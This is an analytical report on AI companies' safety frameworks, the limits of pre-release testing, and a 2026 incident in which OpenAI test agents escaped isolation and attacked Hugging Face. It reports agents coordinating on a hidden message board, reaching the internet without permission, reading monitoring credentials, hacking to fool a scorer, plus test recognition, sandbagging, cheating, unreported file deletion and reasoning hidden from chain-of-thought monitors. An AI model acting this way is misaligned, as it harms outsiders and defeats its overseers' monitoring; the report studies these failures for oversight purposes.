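Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, since a policy may allow the company to change it, and people may still have good reason to feel misled if the company let them believe otherwise.

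### What replaced it

Besides the two lists, version 3.0 introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals that Anthropic grades itself against. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they aren't hard commitments.

One goal in the roadmap was to find jailbreaks in Anthropic's biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October 2026, after building an automated system and comparing it with reward programmes run between April and September. However, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

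The risk reports cover some models that only staff can use, which is valuable because a model can do damage before its public release. Anthropic must also disclose in them when its practice has departed from its description, and the August report disclosed the 11 months without classifiers. This counts in favour of the new system, though the disclosure came long after the gap began.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models whose risks are unacceptable. A company that broke a promise to pause would have faced public outrage and perhaps regulators, while admitting to high risk in a report and justifying deployment anyway "will not trigger the same reaction". They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. If the problem is that no company can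 act alone, they say, Anthropic should press harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

Defenders of the change doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They argue that in a crisis, keeping its promise to pause would have forced Anthropic either to fall behind or to use its exception and claim that it was adding little risk, whether or not that was true. They prefer a company that admits its limits. They also note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost was similar.

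Their preference for honesty is persuasive as far as it goes, but Anthropic had options besides keeping the promise or dropping it. Williams and Freund themselves suggest smaller promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deploys a model above a certain level of ability.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4 was still in force in early December. Some changes tightened the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each time it removes material from the public version of a report. Other changes loosened the policy or were mixed. Anthropic now has to show the complete report to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff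 with ordinary clearance. In May, it changed the threshold for novel biological weapons. To meet the threshold, a model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is a higher bar than giving significant help, but the weapon need only be as destructive as COVID-19, whereas before it had to be far worse.

Anthropic has several times changed a rule at about the time the rule began to constrain it. In 2024 it admitted, in its log of changes to the policy (2026), that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the deadline from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing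 that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement.

Each change came with a reason, and some of the reasons are good. For instance, rushed tests may be worse than slightly late ones. Anthropic also publishes a log of its changes, which makes this criticism possible. But a safety policy commits a company to little if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

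### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The new policy faced its first serious test in November 2026, over its threshold for automated research, which is its warning sign for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress is running, or will run, at twice the fastest pace Anthropic saw over an extended period before AI contributed much to research. The second condition also requires that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason for the faster pace and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

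Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the gain in one year is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. After studying a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold gain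 in a year instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely.

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. By early November there were stronger signs that it had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic was already past the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in a filing for its share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

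Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, which gave it more time to prepare. Measurements of progress lag behind the research that produces it, and the company admitted in the same filings that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

This finding had modest consequences, however. At this threshold Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats from employees and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of alignment and an outside review of its risk reports. It promises to delay a model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Under the old policy, the same finding could have required Anthropic to act on its promise to pause.

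Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic announced a six-week training delay. None of the measures it lists for this threshold required the delay, so the decision is better evidence of the company's restraint than of the policy's strength.

Outside review has limits too. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason for a company worried about a race. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore has a second opinion from people who saw the data, but can't check how they reached it.

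### Confidence and results

MIRI objects that the frameworks imply a confidence the companies haven't justified. That objection would hold even if the companies kept all their promises, because a framework protects people only if the company has thought of the right dangers, its tests reveal them in time and its safeguards work. SaferAI's results support the objection, since companies scored worst on finding unknown dangers and on stating how much risk they accept.

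Anthropic's risk reports offer a partial answer. The August report bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims and lists ways they might be wrong, such as a sudden change in behaviour as models grow. This comes much closer to showing the reasoning behind the company's conclusions. But the main claims are in words rather than numbers. For example, the report calls severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed "very unlikely", which a reader could take to mean one chance in 20 or one in a million.

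Defenders of the frameworks can point to results. Anthropic says it developed the ASL-3 classifiers, which it switched on in May 2025, because it needed to comply with its own policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies have since built their own bioweapon filters. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own influence here, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

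The frameworks have changed what companies do, mainly in how they handle biological weapons risks, where a company can identify the danger and build a filter against it. For loss of control, the danger behind the most serious version of the charge, they have so far led mostly to plans, monitoring and reports.

### What outsiders now require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes previously voluntary safety frameworks legally enforceable for large developers. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks and includes models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

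As a side effect, the law makes a company harder to fine if its framework is vague. Companies can also put their promises to the public and to the state in separate documents. Anthropic, for example, meets its legal duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a court might not treat a broken promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California allows 15 days. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The reporting deadline may matter more than the fine, since it limits how long a company can keep a serious failure secret.

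Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit could have caught a lapse like Anthropic's missing classifiers, but it will help less with a weak framework if the auditor only has to check that the company followed it.

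The European Union has stricter requirements for what the frameworks contain. Its AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. For each major risk, they must also define levels that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A threshold that depends on the word "severe" would probably not meet that standard.

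At the federal level, the United States still relies on companies' promises. Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have common standards to audit against.

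## What tests before release can and cannot show

A safety framework can't protect people from dangers its tests miss, so the complaint that developers don't know what they are releasing is partly a claim about how much those tests can detect.

### Four kinds of evaluation

The quickest tests are benchmarks, sets of questions or problems with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has contributions from over 100 experts, cites a benchmark on solving problems in virology laboratories, on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists. A model that does badly on such questions probably can't help much with work that depends on the answers. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but anyone hoping to use that knowledge still needs equipment, materials and practical skill.

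In agent tasks, testers give a model tools and a goal and let it work on its own. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hid pieces of text in simulated computer systems and had models break in to find them. If a model succeeds without cheating, it has the ability, at least in that setting. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the same model might succeed with better instructions, better tools or more attempts.

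Red-teamers test a model by acting as attackers. They might try to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon, and they can change tactics in response to its answers. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but finding nothing proves much less because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, faults often escape notice, especially when the team has limited access or resources. The outcome also depends on who is on the team and how many rounds of attack they try.

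The number of attempts can change the picture completely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests for help with chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would get through to Gemini at least once with probability

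1 − (1 − 0.057)²⁰ ≈ 69%

and to GPT-6.2 Astra with probability 25%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that monitors use may ban the attacker first. Still, a low percentage for one attempt can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's help. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the AI rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use it. These trials come closest to showing how much a model would help someone cause harm, but their results apply only to similar people, tasks and models.

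### How much a clean result proves

Suppose testers run a model n times and it never does anything dangerous. If the probability of dangerous behavior in each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is above roughly 3/n. So 3,000 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. But if people then used the model 100 million times a day, a rate just below that would mean almost 100,000 failures a day.

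Skilled testers can do better than this by focusing on situations where they expect trouble. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, even a million clean runs may prove very little. A developer can accept occasional wrong answers from a chatbot and fix the model later, but no practical number of clean runs would be enough by itself when a failure could kill many people.

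### Biology, where good scores removed the reassurance

Until recently, developers could help rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). That argument no longer worked once models overtook the experts. In 2025 OpenAI switched on extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as a precaution, though it said it lacked "definitive evidence" that they were needed. Google DeepMind added protections after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning under its safety framework. Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4, also because it was unsure of the risk.

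Anthropic calls this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity", and it was one of the company's reasons for dropping its promise to pause. Researchers can't resolve the uncertainty by asking volunteers to make a weapon, and even publishing the results of a close imitation might break national security laws or the treaty that bans biological weapons. They therefore use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

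*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this kind. In summer 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the people judging their work didn't know who had used AI.

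The main outcome was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stood in for the work of building a virus. The table compares the result with what people had expected.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence. This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but too few people finished in either group to provide good evidence that the models made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from about 7% to 12%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three.

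Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the trial's five tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, and it makes a tenfold improvement very unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report.

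The trial may have underestimated what a determined person could do with AI. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without being caught. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

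The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A team of four took more than a year to set it up, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, companies were selling newer models. An organiser writes in METR's article that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and that a developer usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Anthropic makes the same complaint about a laboratory trial it supported.

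Cost is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. The organiser therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quick tests still predict what people can do. This means releasing models first and learning more about them later, which is tolerable only if the company can tighten safeguards in time. A company can't do that with a model whose parameters anyone can download, because it can't recall the copies.

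Even a clear trial result would leave people to judge how much it changes the real-world risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Laboratory skill is one of several things an attacker needs, so AI may increase the risk of an attack by less than it increases success in a trial.

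The companies were sensible to add safeguards before anyone had proved the danger, and they deserve credit for it. But the public is now relying on filters to contain an ability that nobody has managed to measure. A filter can also fail without an attacker defeating it, as happened when contractor exchanges at Anthropic went unfiltered for 11 months.

### What tests miss

Testers can easily miss an ability, partly because outsiders can take months to develop techniques that make a new model more useful, as METR's article notes. A company that tests for two weeks may therefore measure a weaker system than the one its customers will have months later, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

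Companies also can't test for a danger nobody has thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Even familiar dangers turn up in unexpected forms. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people got past models' safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

A model that scores well on benchmarks may still do badly in real use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so a developer looking only at those scores would have missed the increase in errors.

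Such cases support Mollen's point that some knowledge can only come from real use. Defenders of iterative deployment who rely on this point concede much of what critics mean by an experiment on the public, because users are the ones who encounter the faults.

### When a model recognises a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote in its reasoning during one evaluation that the tasks made no sense and were "possibly" a clue that it was being tested. Some experiments also found what researchers call sandbagging, in which models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

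If a model can recognise tests, the results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test but does so in 5% of other situations. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 × 5% = 1% of them, a fifth of the rate in real use. If it recognises 98%, they will see misbehaviour in only 0.1%. A developer comparing two models could therefore conclude that one was safer when it was only better at recognising tests.

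Few models are likely to be that consistent, and one that recognises a test may behave no differently. But the possibility that a model behaves better when it recognises a test weakens the most reassuring kind of finding. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. This is good news, but it is weaker evidence of safety if Argon recognised that it was being tested.

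Cheating can also make models look more capable than they are. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had attempted it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the task. A model that does this may appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only found a way round it. The Decoder gives rates for five models on hacking tasks, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, though nobody had prompted them to cheat. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answer, as well as whether the answer was right.

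### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. Reading it is one of the few ways to notice that a model has recognised that it is being tested or is planning to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this could be "far more effective" than watching only what a model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the method promising but warns that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

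The method depends on how developers train the model. If they reward good results and leave the model's written reasoning alone, it has no direct incentive to hide anything there. If they also penalise bad thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down but keep acting as before.

During one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the run by the written reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google published the episode to explain why it doesn't normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It deserves credit for that, but the case also shows that a simple training mistake can damage one of the main tools for checking the result.

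OpenAI has tried to keep the same rule since its first reasoning models, and calls this kind of monitoring its main bet for checking whether alignment works. Yet Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that its ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
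- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

AISI's results fit his account, since the models it tested often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the method, partly by combining it with direct monitoring of activity inside the network. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. His assessment is among the most damaging evidence against the claim that developers know enough, because he is the chief scientist of a company that relies on the method and has good reason to want it to work.

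### Short deadlines and limited access

Some of the ignorance has simpler causes, such as too little time, access and money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. They often had to share one connection that limited how many requests they could send, so they couldn't run large tests before release. Harder tests also use more computing power, and some are becoming too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a hard enough hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

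Outside testers also know much less about a model than its developer does. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this, such as protecting trade secrets. But a tester who can only send questions to the finished model may be unable to learn about an accident like Google's.

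Companies mostly give testers access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on the companies' "good side". He thinks the short deadlines and limited connections result from this. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it, and the company can favour uncritical testers.

Access has improved for some outsiders. In its policy, Anthropic promises reviewers of its risk reports full or nearly full access to the text, and its embedded evaluators should see more than a tester with a shared connection.

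The lack of time is harder to excuse than the limits of the science, because a company can give its testers six weeks by releasing the model later. It would lose some ground to its rivals, which is a reason for a legal minimum for testing time that applies to every company. Competition is a weaker reason for telling the public that outsiders have tested a model when they had three days.

### How widely models differ

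Gray Swan's tracker compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model worked through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating included tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the model should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

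| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a developer whose model cheats in half its runs can't plausibly say that current methods allow nothing better. Knowing which company made a model isn't enough to predict how it will behave, since Google made both a fairly well-behaved model and the worst one in the table.

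How developers rank may depend on the test. In AISI's hacking tasks, all three OpenAI models cheated more often than both of Anthropic's, while in Gray Swan's comparison OpenAI came first. The two tests used different models, and Pachocki says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI tested. OpenAI may have improved, or Gray Swan's scenarios may suit OpenAI's models better. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes a misleading result less likely.

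A low rate of cheating is good for people who use agents at work, but it doesn't measure catastrophic risk. A model could behave well in nearly every ordinary task and still fail in a rare situation where much more is at stake.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

The best example of testing working as the companies say it should came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, citing a leap in hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. No threshold in Anthropic's safety policy required the restriction, and the company gave up sales to a wider market while it lasted.

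A company can also gain from announcing that its product is too powerful to release, so an outside check matters. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. Anthropic was therefore right about an important part of its claim, but the evidence didn't support the most dramatic reading of it.

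On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model. By then, organisations in Project Glasswing had a head start of about two months. The delay was modest, but repairs made during it left fewer weaknesses for later users to exploit.

A model's ability to hack is unusually easy to test. A break-in either works or it doesn't, and testers can have the model attempt one in a simulated network and get a result within days. There is no comparable test for biological dangers, and a test for loss of control would have to work even though the model might detect it. The Mythos case shows that a company will sometimes act on a clear warning, so the greater worry is dangers for which tests don't give one.

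Restricting a model's release also does nothing to prevent harm it might do beforehand. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or in a company's own tests. He wants outsiders to start testing models during training. Axios quoted him about a week after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a safety test.

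## When models broke out during testing

In July 2026, frontier models that were still being tested by their developer attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. This is the best-documented case of frontier models harming outsiders during testing, and three other developers have since disclosed similar incidents. Case reports like these can show in detail how a company's precautions failed, but not how often such failures happen.

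### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To see the models' full abilities, the company ran them without the safeguards it puts on its products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but both restrictions failed.

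The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents on an internal OpenAI system, which becomes an improvised message board |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and others reaching the internet without permission |
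| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the board and decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the system and it fails. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the board, and resumes testing. Agents start a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
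| 19 July | Agents take control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and tells the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. OpenAI (2026) also found that they used other people's accounts on four more online services. It found no effect on its customers' data.

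Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. At first, the staff could not tell whose AI it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any OpenAI data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used, but Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

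OpenAI admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the run on 27 June would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from a later batch of tests. But the staff who handled the alert had traced it to the message board, and eight days later the leaders responding to the system failure did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the system and restarted the tests.

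OpenAI might also have caught the agents by using other AI programs to read their chains of thought, as it already did in much of its training but not in these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that estimate is probably generous because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving the monitors. Still, these failures had little to do with the unsolved science of alignment, since OpenAI could have used a monitor it already had and passed a warning from one team to another.

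### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first explanation was that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. It then invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

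About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The tasks also contributed, because many were impossible and the agents rarely gave up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

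Many agents joined the attack even though their reasoning showed they recognised the problem. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused, but over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part. This makes the attack hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding of instructions. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, as when an agent received a high score for copying a program it was supposed to recreate. The company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

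The outside review has limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and say they noted anything OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But OpenAI set the period they could study, and the seven questions the two sides agreed on did not cover its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators could not run the main model. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of Sol had joined the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. Even so, the review corrected OpenAI's account of the motive, which is a good reason to involve outsiders.

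### The halt in training

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks, for the newest models OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Product work and most research continued.

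OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company has since isolated its test systems more strictly and extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are now expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule makes pausing the default in such cases, whereas on 27 June staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

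Outside experts quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gave the measures qualified approval. Adam Gleave, head of the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought they were "probably enough" to stop the current generation of agents from causing harm, but asked how OpenAI would keep up as models improved. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that "pacing buys time, not safety". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said it is always hard to tell from outside whether a company is sincere about pausing.

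OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack. The company said its new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The halt shows that a leading developer can stop valuable work for weeks when it is alarmed enough. But OpenAI decided what to pause, what counted as repaired and when to resume, and the outside investigators did not help check the repairs.

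### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

While OpenAI was dealing with the attack, it found that Astra, a new model that was not involved, might have reached the highest danger level in the company's safety framework. This was the framework's hardest test so far.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm both during development and before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation,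 the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

The framework contained a security standard for High, the level below Critical, but none yet for Critical itself. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. It had not done so by 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It was still rewriting the framework 11 days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

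In August, OpenAI set stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Whether this satisfied the duty to halt depends on when OpenAI had "specified" the missing standard, and OpenAI decides that under the framework. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought the slowdown broadly fitted the policy. That reading is reasonable, but it also shows how little the rule requires, since a company can write the missing standard itself, declare that it meets it and continue.

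OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the model its formal rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The same announcement declared the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical since 7 August, so the relevant gap is the 27 days between that warning and the release, rather than the final two.

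OpenAI justified the release mainly on four grounds:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
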